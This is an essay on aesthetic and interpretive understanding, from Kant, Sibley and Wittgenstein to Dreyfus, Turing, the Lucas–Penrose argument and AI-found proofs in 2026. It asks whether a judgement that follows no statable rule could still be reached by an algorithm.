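Kant gives two reasons for expecting agreement. The first is that pleasure that doesn't come from my private wants must come from something I can assume in everybody. This doesn't follow, because people also have quirks. I might love a tune because of something odd about my hearing. His better reason is that free play uses only the capacities anyone needs to know anything. That would explain how other people *could* share my pleasure, but not why the same painting should produce it in all of us. Kant admits that people often make mistakes about beauty, for instance when they mistake a charming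 colour for a beautiful form.

### Delicate or insipid?

In *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959), the British philosopher Frank Sibley turned from beauty to more specific words, such as "graceful", "delicate", "garish" and "balanced". He argued that no description in other terms is enough to show that one of these words applies.

Suppose a friend tells you over the phone that she has bought a vase that is pale pink, slightly curving, lightly mottled and made of thin china. You might bet that it is delicate. But when you see it, it may turn out to be insipid, because pale colours and gentle curves are typical of insipid things too. A more detailed description would not remove the risk. Even if we had a name for every shade of pink, the shade that makes one vase delicate could spoil another. Similarly, a regular metre gives one poem its strength and makes another monotonous.

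Sibley compared aesthetic words such as "delicate" with other words that lack strict definitions. Nobody can list exactly what makes a person intelligent, but being good at chess can only count towards it, and with enough such abilities we can no longer deny that someone is intelligent. Lawyers can say that an offer and an acceptance make a contract unless there was fraud, duress or insanity. We have no rule of either kind for concluding that something is delicate. Rules can only exclude some descriptions. For example, a picture consisting of a few pale blue and grey bars on a fawn background cannot be garish, but it could be serene, sickly or neither.

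He thought that the vase's delicacy depends on its other features. The vase is delicate because of its particular curve in combination with its colours, not because curved things are delicate in general.

Sibley also imagined a man without taste who tries to hide it by generalising from what other people say about vases, and who often says the right thing. Sibley denied that this man has begun to grasp what delicacy is, for two reasons. A slight change in a vase could ruin his calculations, and he has no more reason to choose delicate things for himself than a deaf man has to avoid noisy places. The first reason weakens as his guesses improve. Someone who had studied ten million vases might rarely be wrong, but he would still not see what other people see. Guessing what is delicate, like spotting a rebuke, may be computable even if nobody can state the rule.

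### The words of a poem

In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein wrote that understanding a sentence is much more like understanding a musical theme than one might think. A pianist who slows down and plays more softly at a certain point may feel that she does so because she knows what the theme is about. If you ask her what it is about, she can't say. She can only compare it with something that has the same pattern, for instance by saying that it is as if someone were drawing a conclusion here, or adding a remark in brackets.

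He then distinguished two ways we speak of understanding a sentence. In one, another sentence that says the same thing can replace it. In the other, no other sentence can, any more than one musical theme can replace another. Thomas Gray's "Elegy Written in a Country Churchyard" (1751) begins "The curfew tolls the knell of parting day". A traveller who wants to know whether it is getting late could learn as much from "A bell is ringing because it is evening". But a knell is a funeral bell, so in Gray's line the day seems to be dying, and the long vowels make its death seem slow. Someone who thought the two sentences interchangeable would understand the facts about the bell but not the line as poetry.

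Wittgenstein denied that "understanding" has two separate meanings here, and said that both uses make up his concept of understanding. He was describing how he wanted to use the word more than arguing for it, but ordinary conversation supports his view. Daniel could have written to Ruth, "You have let me down again." That would have stated his complaint but lost the politeness with which he hid the hurt. To understand him fully, Ruth needed to notice both what he meant and why he chose those particular words.

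People usually try to explain music by comparing it with language, but Guy Dammann points out that Wittgenstein fairly consistently used music to explain language. *Wittgenstein and Aesthetics* finds an interest in non-conceptual encounters with reality throughout his work and connects it with Kant. Marchesin (2022) reports that Roger Scruton and Oswald Hanfling resist the comparison between music and language because they deny that understanding language can be a kind of inner experience, whereas Hanfling, for one, defines musical understanding by the feelings that accompany listening or playing. Their objection is more convincing for a railway timetable than for Gray's line, because a reader who felt nothing slow or solemn in that line would seem to have missed something.

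### How to hear a phrase

If nobody can put the meaning of a musical theme into other words, it is unclear how one person could help another understand it. Wittgenstein thought that looking at how people do this would show what "meaning" is in this case.

Suppose Vera is teaching Jonas the prelude in C major that opens Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier*. It has hardly any tune. For most of it, the player spreads one chord over eight notes, repeats them and moves on to the next chord. Near the end, the lowest note stays the same for eight bars while the harmonies above it change. Jonas plays all the right notes, but he makes these bars sound just like the ones before.

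Vera tells Jonas to listen to the bottom note, which has stopped moving. When this makes no difference, she says the passage is like somebody standing at the door with their coat on who keeps thinking of one more thing to say. She plays it twice, first evenly and then with a slight hesitation before the bass moves. The third time, she raises a hand and holds it up until the low C. Jonas laughs and tries again, and now the bars sound as if they are waiting for something.

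Sibley described how critics work in much the same way. They point out features that anyone can see or hear, name the quality they want to get across, and offer similes and contrasts. They ask what difference it would make if that yellow were lighter. They repeat themselves, and if one metaphor fails they try several more. Sometimes a critic achieves more with a sweep of the arm than by talking. Sibley accepted that none of this proves that a picture is graceful, but he found that no stranger than being unable to prove by gestures that a chess game will end in mate in ten moves.

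Vera has not proved anything, but she has given Jonas reasons, and the reasons could have been bad. If she had told him the passage was like a parade, he could have played it that way and heard that it didn't work. She can also find out whether he has understood. If he notices a held bass note in another piece next week and does something sensible with it, he has learned more than how to copy her.

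### Bowie's saxophone

Andrew Bowie, a British philosopher and jazz saxophonist, thinks philosophers should treat lessons like Vera's as a model of understanding in general. In *The Aesthetic Dimensions of Modern Philosophy* (2024), he says philosophers who think of meaning only in verbal terms miss much of how people make sense of the world. Philosophers usually try to win arguments, while musicians, who also disagree about art, have to agree on a great deal before they can play together. Musicians also try to play perfectly while knowing that they never will, and this keeps them going. Bowie thinks reading a text is similar, since someone could always read it better.

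The musicologist James Currie, in a review of Bowie's *Music, Philosophy, and Modernity* (2007), describes an experiment he often uses in teaching, in which he plays his students the same Bach prelude and asks what it means. One student may hear an old woman remembering her life as she walks through a forest, while others list emotions. They enjoy answering and keep offering new interpretations, but the class gets no closer to *the* meaning. Listing the notes and harmonies instead also seems to leave something out. Currie concludes that an activity can be meaningful without having a specific meaning.

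The students' enthusiasm shows that the music matters to them but doesn't show that they have understood it, and the old woman in the forest may be a daydream. Jonas's lesson is better evidence of understanding because he could have failed it. But Currie's class shows why "What does it mean?" can be the wrong test. Jonas could not have answered it either, before or after the lesson.

Bowie's musicians depend on other people more fully than Kant's solitary judge does. A saxophonist who hears the drummer hold back has to respond at once, and the drummer may respond in turn. One of Bowie's examples is the East-West Divan, an orchestra that the conductor Daniel Barenboim and the literary critic Edward Said founded in 1999 so that musicians from Israel and other Middle Eastern countries could play together. Its members respond to one another across a conflict, though their agreement about the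 music may not extend to anything else.

Bowie also rejects much of what philosophers write about music, because he thinks they turn a changing human practice into a fixed object of theory. Tomas McAuley, in *Missing the Wrong Target*, replies that this is a caricature, since many philosophers have written about improvisation and performance, and they revise their theories when music doesn't fit them. McAuley still welcomes Bowie's attempt at a philosophy that starts from music. If McAuley is right, we can both learn from music-making and analyse it in concepts.

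### Knowledge, feeling or training?

Someone could accept everything so far and still deny that it involves understanding. Kant says that a judgement of taste is "not a cognitive judgement". He thought that the green of a meadow belongs to the meadow, but that the pleasure we take in it gives us no knowledge of any object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* likewise describes subjectivity and universality as Kant's two basic conditions for such a judgement. If Vera and Jonas merely share a feeling, as two people might share a dislike of coriander, the lesson is not an example of understanding.

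This objection applies more to beauty than to the words Sibley discussed, such as "delicate". By "taste" he meant an ability to notice things, not a set of preferences. A collector can see that a vase is delicate and dislike it for that reason. Jonas can hear that the passage is unresolved and still find Bach dull.

The American philosopher Catherine Elgin goes further and argues that art advances understanding the way samples do. A card in a paint shop has a colour, a size and a weight, but customers use it only as a sample of its colour. The card *exemplifies* the colour, which means it both has the colour and refers to it. In *True Enough* (2017), Elgin applies this idea to works of art and scientific experiments, both of which draw attention to features we might otherwise overlook. A work can also exemplify a feature it has only metaphorically, as sad music exemplifies sadness. Bach's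 prelude might exemplify how something that stays still can become urgent when everything around it changes. Jonas could then recognise the same pattern at a family dinner where one person has stopped talking.

Everyone knows which feature of a paint card matters, but we have to interpret a prelude to find out what it exemplifies, so Elgin's account still relies on the kind of judgement that Vera was teaching. The account also creates a problem for defenders of the five-step argument, because the more closely a work of art resembles an experiment, the less it shows that understanding people and their works differs in kind from understanding nature.

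Another doubt is that critics agree only because they have had the same training. Sibley's description of how children learn aesthetic words makes this doubt plausible. Adults tell them that a piece of music is skipping or dawdling, and show them roses and autumn leaves long before they mention grass. Later, as Kant observed, we say that people who disagree with us have no taste, which preserves agreement by discounting their judgements.

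Needing training to judge art doesn't show that aesthetic qualities are imaginary, since people also need training to identify mushrooms. Sibley adds that children skip and clap to music of their own accord, and that teaching would fail if they didn't. The difficulty is that a mistake about mushrooms can make you ill, whereas judgements about a prelude have no such independent check, only weaker ones. We can see whether pupils notice things nobody has pointed out to them, whether people with different training come to agree, and whether pupils ever reject what they were taught. These checks make it unlikely that aesthetic agreement comes only from training, but they leave open how much of it does.

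### Kelly on Schoenberg

People do turn against their teachers. Arnold Schoenberg rejected conventional keys, and a concert he conducted in Vienna on 31 March 1913 ended in a riot during an orchestral song by Alban Berg. He went on to arrange the twelve notes of the scale so that none of them dominates. Film composers and jazz musicians have since adopted his techniques.

In *A philosopher argues that an AI can't be an artist* (MIT Technology Review, 2019), the philosopher Sean Dorrance Kelly argues that a new idea counts as creative only if some community eventually accepts it as good, even if this takes generations. A machine can already imitate Bach well enough to fool experts, but we judge the results by a standard that Bach and others set. Schoenberg changed the standard itself, which Kelly thinks no machine can do.

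Kelly says that we could easily build a machine that changes its own rules and produces music as strange as Schoenberg's was in 1913. But listeners accepted Schoenberg because they could hear in his music a vision of how the world should be, one that was spare, clean and modern. Kelly argues that algorithms are not moral agents, so it would be a mistake to hear such a vision in a machine's music, just as it would be a mistake to call a monkey a great playwright because it happened to type *Othello*.

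In Kelly's view, games are different because they have an objective measure of success. Experts learned new ways of playing Go from the program AlphaGo, and they knew its play was worth studying because it won. He even allowed that a machine that found a clever proof might count as a creative mathematician. So for him, working by algorithm rules out the kind of creativity that changes what people think is good, but not every kind.

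The monkey is a poor comparison for a program trained on thousands of scores. The monkey types *Othello* by accident, but the program's music depends systematically on what people have written and enjoyed. Kelly also says that composers need not know they are responding to their society's needs, as long as listeners can interpret their work that way. This makes it harder to see why listeners could not interpret a machine's work the same way.

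Suppose a program composes choral pieces in which each singer always breaks off mid-phrase and another completes the line. The first audiences laugh, but a few choirs keep singing the pieces because they like depending on one another for every ending. Composers begin to write this way too. Forty years later, many people find older hymns lonely. The program's pieces started this change in the community's standards.

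Kelly would deny that this makes the program an artist. He grants that people may come to credit machines with genius, as they once did with lifeless totems, but says this would be because "we will have denigrated ourselves". He could also say that the choirs and composers, not the program, found a vision of living together in the pieces. The French composer Olivier Messiaen similarly based much of his music on birdsong, and people don't credit the birds with a vision of modern life.

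This is a reasonable reply, but it turns Kelly's claim into one about who deserves the credit. A machine could then change what people count as music in the sense that a blackbird can, and nothing that happened to music afterwards would show he was wrong. He makes an exception for a machine that could persuade others of the worth of its ideas, in a way that we had to accept as an attempt to communicate. Such a machine would be like Pinocchio, and we would owe it the dignity we owe a human being. He thinks present methods are not leading to such a machine.

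### Mersch on judging what is new

In *(Un)creative Artificial Intelligence*, the German philosopher Dieter Mersch instead argues that producing something new is easy, since a random-number generator can do it, and that the creative part is recognising which novelties are worth keeping. He thinks this takes reflective judgement in Kant's sense, because a work that changes the standards cannot be judged by a standard that existed before it. He concludes that such judgement cannot be calculated, since it has to come before any calculation of value and make it possible.

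Early attempts to calculate beauty support his case. The American mathematician George David Birkhoff proposed the formula

M = O / C

where M is a thing's aesthetic value, O is its order and C is its complexity. The formula favours whatever is tidy and simple. In the 1960s the German computer artist Georg Nees used random numbers to generate drawings of lines and squares, and stopped the machine when the results became too chaotic. Nees's own eye decided what was good. Frieder Nake, another pioneer, admitted in 2012 that trying to measure aesthetic value had been a vain attempt.

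Mersch finds the same gap in newer systems. In 2018 a French group called Obvious used two neural networks to make the *Portrait of Edmond Belamy*, which sold for more than $430,000. The group trained them on 15,000 portraits from the fourteenth to the twentieth century. One network generated pictures, and the other was trained to distinguish them from portraits by people. People still chose which picture to show. Mersch says that the second network discriminated but did not judge, because a picture can look like a human portrait without being good.

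In *Kann KI Kunst?* ("Can AI do art?"), Mersch (2025) extends the criticism to programs that make pictures from written instructions. He complains that they produce clichés, such as lonely figures in front of vast landscapes, but he also says that whether such pictures are art depends on one's concept of art. In *Kommentar*, Trogemann, Heck and Kuhn (2020) agree with much of his earlier essay but object to his understanding of algorithms and art.

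Mersch's response to the choral pieces would be more complicated than Kelly's. He holds that nothing counts as creative until it has gained acceptance over time, and these pieces have had forty years to gain it. But he denies that audiences make something art by liking it, just as a majority vote doesn't make a scientific theory true. He would probably say that it was the choirs who judged the unfinished phrases worth keeping.

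The harder case is a program that writes ten thousand pieces, discards nearly all of them, and gives reasons for its choice that the choirs find convincing. Mersch could say that the program learned its standards from people, so the judgement is still theirs. But Vera learned hers from people too, so he would have to add that she can turn against what she learned, as Schoenberg did, whereas a program can only vary it. Kant's account of beauty implies that a program without feelings could not make a judgement of taste, because such a judgement rests on pleasure. A listener could still find the program's music beautiful, just as they can find a flower beautiful without asking who made it. Kant's account does not settle whether a program could turn against what it learned.

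## Does "non-calculative" mean that no algorithm could do it?

The five-step argument that no algorithm can understand people works only if "calculation" means the same thing in every step. Someone who calls understanding non-calculative may mean that it doesn't aim at a result, that nobody can state the rules for it, or that no algorithm could produce it. The conclusion follows directly from the third meaning, but the first two require a further argument.

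Suppose Asha is writing to Joan, whose husband Walter has just died. Walter was Asha's neighbour for nineteen years, and he used to sing hymns in the garden, loudly and out of tune. Asha wonders whether to mention the singing. It might make Joan smile, or it might seem to mock the man she buried on Tuesday. After a while Asha includes it and adds that the street is too quiet now.

### Thinking that isn't for anything

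Heidegger explained what he meant by calculative thinking in a speech in his home town of Messkirch on 30 October 1955. People who think this way take certain conditions as given and plan around them for some purpose, counting on definite results, and they move quickly from one prospect to the next. Meditative thinking means dwelling on the meaning of things. It is no help in practical business, and it takes practice and the patience of a farmer waiting to see whether the seed will come up. Heidegger thought that anybody could do it, starting with whatever lay closest to them, and that people needed both kinds of thinking. He feared that the successes of the atomic age would lead them to accept calculative thinking as the only kind.

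Asha does some of each. She calculates when she works out whether she can still catch the last post. When she puts down her pen and thinks about what it was like to live next door to Walter, she isn't trying to get anything, even if doing so improves her letter.

Heidegger said that thinking can be calculative without using numbers or a computer. Thinking is calculative because of its purpose, so we can't tell whether it is calculative by finding out that it runs in fixed steps. If neuroscientists discovered that every cell in Asha's brain follows a rule that a computer could carry out, she would still have been remembering Walter for no further purpose.

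The pressure that shaped a system need not be the aim of what it does now. Natural selection shaped human brains by how well they helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but Asha is not thinking about Walter in order to reproduce. So a follower of Heidegger cannot show that a language model is different from a person just by pointing out that developers adjust it towards an end they have chosen, such as better predictions or higher ratings. A better argument is that people meditate on what matters to them, and that nothing matters to a language model. That may be true, but the argument would apply equally to a machine that did not run on algorithms.

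Heidegger's complaint was about people. In 1951 he told his students that the most thought-provoking thing about their time was that "we are still not thinking". *Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI* (Thomson, 2025) takes up this remark in discussing current technology. Heidegger contrasted two kinds of thinking to warn about how people might come to live, and he offered no proof that a machine could never do what Asha did.

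### Rules for using rules

Suppose a book of etiquette advises Asha to share a memory of the dead person if it will comfort the mourner. She still has to decide whether a memory of the singing will comfort Joan. It might help to add a second rule, that funny memories comfort people who used to laugh about them. But Joan used to roll her eyes and shut the kitchen window, which may or may not have been a way of laughing. If there were a third rule, about eye-rolling, Asha would still have to decide whether it applied to Joan.

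Kant described this regress in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). It takes judgement to decide whether a case falls under a rule, and any further rules to guide that judgement would take judgement to apply too. Kant concluded that judgement is a talent people can exercise but cannot be taught, and he remarked that a doctor or a judge may know many excellent rules and still misapply them. Schleiermacher likewise called interpretation an art because its rules do not come with further rules for applying them.

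Wittgenstein gave the example of a signpost, which most people follow in the direction the finger points, but which someone could take to mean the opposite direction. If we always needed an interpretation to tell us how to take a sign, we would need another to tell us how to take that interpretation, and so on without end, so we could never act on the sign. Kripke based his doubts about "plus" on these remarks. Wittgenstein himself concluded that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, and that people show it in what they do when they follow the rule or break it.

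The regress argument shows that applying rules must at some point rest on something other than consulting a further rule. In people this may be training, habit or human nature. In a machine it can be the way the machine is built. A pocket calculator's maker arranges the circuits so that pressing 7 + 5 produces 12, and the calculator doesn't have to consult the rules of addition. The regress therefore refutes the idea that understanding is nothing but consulting rules, but not the idea that it comes from a mechanism, because a mechanism can work without consulting anything.

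### Dreyfus and the early programs

The regress was a serious problem for the first generation of AI researchers. The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth College workshop that helped found the field conjectured that every feature of intelligence can be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". The New Atlantis' *Can Machines Have Common Sense?* (a review of a 2021 book by the computer scientist Erik Larson) explains that programmers then tried to write these descriptions themselves, as rules for every relevant circumstance.

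In the mid-1960s the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, asked the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus to assess this work. Braver's *Heidegger on Thinking* (2024) describes how Dreyfus drew on Heidegger's early philosophy. Heidegger had pointed out that people hammering usually just hammer, without first forming the belief that this is a hammer. They add such beliefs only later, when they stop to explain what they were doing. Dreyfus and his brother later argued that beginners follow rules, with clumsy results, and that experts stop following them.

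In *What Computers Can't Do*, first published in 1972, Dreyfus gives examples of recognition in which your sense of the whole determines how the details seem to you. A hazy layer on an apple looks like dust if you think the apple is wax, but like moisture if you think it is fresh. If you reach for a glass of water and get milk by mistake, for a moment you taste neither. Once you realise it is milk, you can tell whether it is sour. Dreyfus thought a digital computer had to work the other way round, starting with details that already had a definite meaning and combining them by strict rules.

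Dreyfus's best evidence came from speech recognition. Programs of the time could recognise between 20 and 100 sound patterns but became unreliable when engineers tried to add more. People hear the same sound wave as different speech sounds depending on what they expect the speaker to mean. Dreyfus thought further progress was unlikely.

*Can Machines Have Common Sense?* makes a similar point about relevance. Its author knows countless things about the mug on his desk, including that it would break if he dropped it from the window, that it would hold a handful of batteries, and that it played no part in the French Revolution. When a draught blows in, all that matters is that the mug can keep his papers in place. A programmer could give a computer a million facts about mugs without telling it which of them matters now, and a rule for choosing among them would restart Kant's regress. The review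 concluded that nobody knew how to put the ability to pick out what matters into a set of instructions or a statistical model.

Dreyfus was right about hand-written rules. But ordinary digital computers now run programs that transcribe the speech of strangers on phones, and language models that will suggest using a mug as a paperweight although no programmer entered that fact. So Dreyfus mistook a weakness in one way of writing programs for a weakness in computers. He also argued that the expectations people bring to what they perceive depend on having a body. Programs that transcribe speech without a body count against this for speech, though it may still be true of skills such as carrying a tray through a crowd.

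### Rules of conduct and laws of behaviour

The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) had already explained why the lack of rules proves so little. A driver may have a rule to stop at red and go at green, but a fault may make the lights show both together. The driver might decide that stopping is safest, and that decision could cause a new difficulty later. Turing agreed that nobody could write rules to cover every eventuality. His opponents argued that a person with a complete set of rules would be a machine, and that people are not machines because they have no such set. The conclusion doesn't follow, because something without a complete set of rules could still be a machine.

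Turing thought the argument seemed convincing because people confused *rules of conduct* with *laws of behaviour*. Rules of conduct are instructions that someone can be aware of and act on, such as "Stop if you see red lights". Laws of behaviour are laws of nature as they apply to a person's body, such as Turing's example "if you pinch him he will squeak". Asha has no complete rules of conduct for writing to widows, but there may still be complete laws of behaviour that determine what she writes.

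He added that we could never be sure, just by watching people, that there were no such laws. He had written a program for the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to study its answers and then predict its answer to a number they had not tried.

Turing's reply shows that the argument from missing rules fails, but it does not show that people are machines a computer could imitate. If brains involve law-governed processes that no algorithm can reproduce, Asha could always obey laws of behaviour and still do something uncomputable.

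### How a network judges a letter

Trained networks are a working example of Turing's distinction. Suppose developers want a network to estimate whether a sentence in a letter of condolence will comfort the person who reads it. They collect many thousands of letters, along with what the readers said about them. The network represents every word as a list of numbers. Each of its units multiplies the numbers it receives by numbers of its own, called weights, and adds up the results. If a unit receives 0.8 and 0.5, and its weights are 1.2 and −0.6, it computes

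(0.8 × 1.2) + (0.5 × −0.6) = 0.96 − 0.30 = 0.66

and passes 0.66 on. In a common design, it passes on zero if the sum is negative. Thousands of units do this at once, and their results go to another layer of units, and so on to the last one, which gives a number between 0 and 1. A number near 1 means that the sentence will probably comfort the reader.

The weights are random at first, so the estimates are worthless. Suppose the network gives 0.3 to a sentence that did comfort its reader. The training program calculates how a slight increase in each weight would have changed the estimate, then adjusts every weight a little to bring the estimate closer to 1. After millions of these corrections, the network may make good estimates for letters that were not in its training data.

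In a transformer, the numbers that represent a word also change with the words around it. "Quiet" gets different numbers in "the street is too quiet now" than in "Walter was a quiet man". This is at least something like the dependence of parts on the whole that Dreyfus thought a digital computer could not have.

As with Daniel's rebuke, no programmer wrote a rule for the judgement. We could call the complete list of weights a rule, but nobody could explain it to Asha, and she could not follow it. So a judgement can be non-calculative in the sense that no statable rule guides it, even though a computer reaches it entirely by arithmetic. Whether anything inside the network amounts to a grasp of grief is a separate question, and researchers have to look inside the network to answer it.

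### Gödel's theorem and the mind

The most famous attempt to prove that human thinking is uncomputable relies on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The theorem is about *formal systems*. A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them, and a machine could check every step of a derivation. A system is *consistent* if nobody can use it to prove both a statement and its denial.

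Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent system F that includes simple arithmetic, a statement G that means, in effect, "F cannot prove G". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* explains why G must be true if F proves only truths. If F could prove G, then G would be true, which would mean that F cannot prove G, a contradiction. So F cannot prove G, and since that is what G means, G is true.

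The British philosopher John Lucas turned this into an argument about minds. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. A machine has a limited number of types of operation and built-in assumptions, so the arithmetical truths it can produce are the theorems of some formal system F.
2. If F is consistent and includes simple arithmetic, there is a statement G that F cannot prove.
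3. So the machine cannot produce G as a truth.
4. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true.
5. So the person can do something that the machine cannot. This holds for any machine, so no machine is a complete model of the mind.

An engineer could add G to the machine's axioms, but that would make a new machine with a new unprovable statement. Lucas shows that the same thing happens even if the machine keeps adding such statements automatically. Turing had objected that a person who wins this way beats only one machine, and that some other machine may be cleverer. Lucas replied that one machine at a time is enough. He compares the dispute to a game in which his opponent has to name a particular machine as the model of the mind, and Lucas then finds a statement that machine can't produce.

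The difficulty is in step 4. Gödel's reasoning shows that *if* F is consistent, then G is true. *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (Chalmers, 1995) points out that F can prove this too. To drop the "if", a person has to know that F is consistent, and Gödel also proved that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Suppose some enormously complicated system F captures Lucas's own mathematical reasoning. If somebody showed him F, he could work out that G is true provided F is consistent. But he might have no way to tell whether F is consistent, which would leave him in the same position as the machine.

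Lucas replies to this objection that people contradict themselves only by mistake, as a machine might malfunction, and that they give up contradictions when they notice them. A formal system can derive any statement from a contradiction, but sane people aren't willing to assert just anything. He thinks we can therefore reasonably say that we are consistent, although we can't prove it formally. Yet he admits that naive set theory, which was deeply embedded in common sense, turned out to be inconsistent, and that we can't be completely sure that arithmetic won't. People can resolve to correct contradictions without knowing that there are none. Engineers could also program a machine to drop any contradictions it found, and its good record could then serve as informal evidence that it was consistent.

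The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose made a more careful version of the argument in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He argued that mathematicians cannot be using an algorithm that they could know to be *sound*, meaning that it produces only truths. Chalmers accepts this, but thinks they may be using a sound algorithm without being able to know it is sound. Penrose found that implausible, because mathematicians could go through the algorithm's axioms and rules and see that each was correct. Chalmers replies that a neural network, or a simulation of a brain, doesn't come as a list of axioms and rules. It takes in a statement and answers yes or no. Logicians can construct a list of rules that gives the same answers, but the rules may be as complicated as the network.

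Penrose also had a second argument, in which a mathematician assumes that she is a particular formal system, adds that she knows she is sound, and reaches a contradiction. Penrose blamed the assumption that she was a formal system. Chalmers shows that her certainty about being sound is enough to cause trouble by itself. Consider this statement:

S: I do not believe S.

Suppose S is the sentence "I don't believe S". Suppose also that I am certain my beliefs are consistent, and that I am good at telling what I believe and what follows from it. If I believed S, I would also believe that I believed S, which contradicts S. Since I am certain that I don't have contradictory beliefs, I conclude that I don't believe S. But that is what S states, so I now believe S and have contradicted myself. None of this reasoning assumes that I am a computer. The natural response, for people and machines alike,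 is to stop claiming to know for certain that we are consistent.

Gödel's conclusion was more cautious than Lucas's or Penrose's. He held that either the human mind surpasses every machine or there are mathematical questions that nobody could ever settle. Koellner quotes Gödel's remark that the existence of such questions would seem to disprove the view that we created mathematics, because a creator necessarily knows all the properties of what he created.

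Even if Lucas were right, he would not have shown that an algorithm cannot understand Joan. He denies only that one machine could simulate all mental behaviour. He says we may be able to build a machine to simulate any particular piece of it, and that would include deciding whether to mention Walter's singing.

### Insight and the proofs of 2026

Penrose believed that mathematicians see truths by a kind of insight that no algorithm has. This is no longer credible if it means that no algorithm can find deep and original proofs. According to Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?*, it became clear around the middle of May 2026 that AI could solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics. De Toffoli and Duede list the main results in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. In May, AI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years. OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes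 problem, about the equations for fluid flow, in September, and solutions to hundreds of other open questions in October.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that it gives the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from the expected number. Alpöge published the proof only as code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, gives its length as 17 million lines, and Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, as more than 250,000 pages.

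These results do not refute the argument from Gödel's theorem. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a sequence of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from two earlier statements, "A" and "if A, then B". A computer could list all such sequences, starting with the shortest, and check each one. Given enough time, it would reach every proof. Lucas and Penrose never denied this. Their argument was about G, which a search through the proofs in F would never reach.

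But such a search would take absurdly long even for a fairly short proof. A system that helps to find a proof of 17 million lines must be able to tell promising steps from hopeless ones, and we call this ability insight in mathematicians. A defender of Penrose could say that Alpöge supplied the insight himself, and mathematicians did argue about how much people had contributed to the Navier–Stokes solution. But the defender would also have to find people who supplied the main ideas for the hundreds of solutions released in October.

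De Toffoli and Duede argue instead that mathematicians want proofs they can grasp, share and learn from, and that a formal proof nobody can follow provides certainty without understanding. *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (Letovsky, 2026) mentions the same worry about OpenAI's proofs. Letovsky wrote a doctoral thesis in the 1980s on what it means to understand a computer program, for which he studied programmers thinking aloud as they worked. Since a proof in Lean is much like a program, he hopes that what people have learned about making software comprehensible might help mathematicians too.

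The complaint is justified, but it concerns what readers get from a proof rather than what it took to find it. Even brilliant mathematicians have given lectures that nobody could follow. A better test would be to ask the model for the proof's main idea and see whether mathematicians could use its answer to prove something else.

### Laws that nobody can write down

The AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue from physics instead of logic. They set out the argument in a 2022 book and defended it against critics two years later, by which time ChatGPT had appeared and had not changed their minds. In outline:

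1. Human intelligence is a complex system, and so is a conversation.
2. We have no mathematics that can model a complex system well enough to predict what it will do.
3. To engineer something that meets a requirement, we need a mathematical model from which we can predict that it will.
4. So we cannot engineer human intelligence.

They use "complex system" to mean one with properties such as evolving, drawing energy from outside, behaving in ways that depend on context, and turning tiny differences in its state into large ones. Such a system is also *non-ergodic*, which means roughly that even a very long record of its past is not a reliable guide to its average behaviour in future. Applying this to conversation, they point out that after a few remarks and replies there are more ways a conversation could have gone than there are stars in the universe, and they conclude that nobody could collect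 enough examples to train a machine to converse.

The huge number of possible conversations doesn't show that no algorithm could learn to converse. There are about 10^60 ways to pick two thirty-digit numbers, far more than the number of stars, but children learn to add such numbers from a few dozen examples because addition is regular. Landgrebe and Smith would say that conversation is not regular enough. They may be right, but we can find out only by testing systems on conversations that are new to them.

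Turing answered a related worry, that a digital computer couldn't imitate the nervous system because a small error about the size of one nerve impulse can make a large difference later. He compared the nervous system with a differential analyser, a machine that calculates with continuously varying quantities. A digital computer could not predict exactly what value such a machine would give for π, but it could give the right sort of answer by choosing at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06. Similarly, a machine that writes to Joan only has to write something a thoughtful neighbour might have written. It doesn't have to predict what Asha would have written that evening.

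Landgrebe and Smith answer critics who make this kind of point by saying that imitating a complex system's output does not make a computer a complex system. This is a fair reply if the question is whether the machine is organised internally like a person, but it doesn't show that the machine can't match what people say. Their point about non-ergodic systems is stronger, because people keep changing how they talk, and a model trained on old conversations will fall behind. But a person who spends twenty years abroad will also fall behind, and both can catch up.

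Step 3 is also doubtful. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that no mathematical model describes how tyres slow a car by friction, yet engineers still design and test tyres. Developers likewise had no theory of grief when they designed the network that judges letters.

Landgrebe and Smith accept that complex systems in nature obey laws, and claim only that we cannot work out what those laws are. Even if human mathematics is limited in this way, a brain may still be doing something that an algorithm could do.

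### A table of every conversation

For conversations of limited length, we can settle whether an algorithm could match what a person says. Suppose a system has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and we consider written exchanges of 1,000 tokens, or about 750 English words, counting both sides. There are 50,000 possibilities for the first token, 50,000 for the second whatever the first was, and so on. The number of possible texts is

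50,000^1,000 = 5^1,000 × 10^4,000 ≈ 10^699 × 10^4,000 = 10^4,699

Including shorter texts would add only about 0.002 per cent. Nearly all of these texts are gibberish, but they include every letter of that length Asha could have written to Joan and every answer Joan could have sent.

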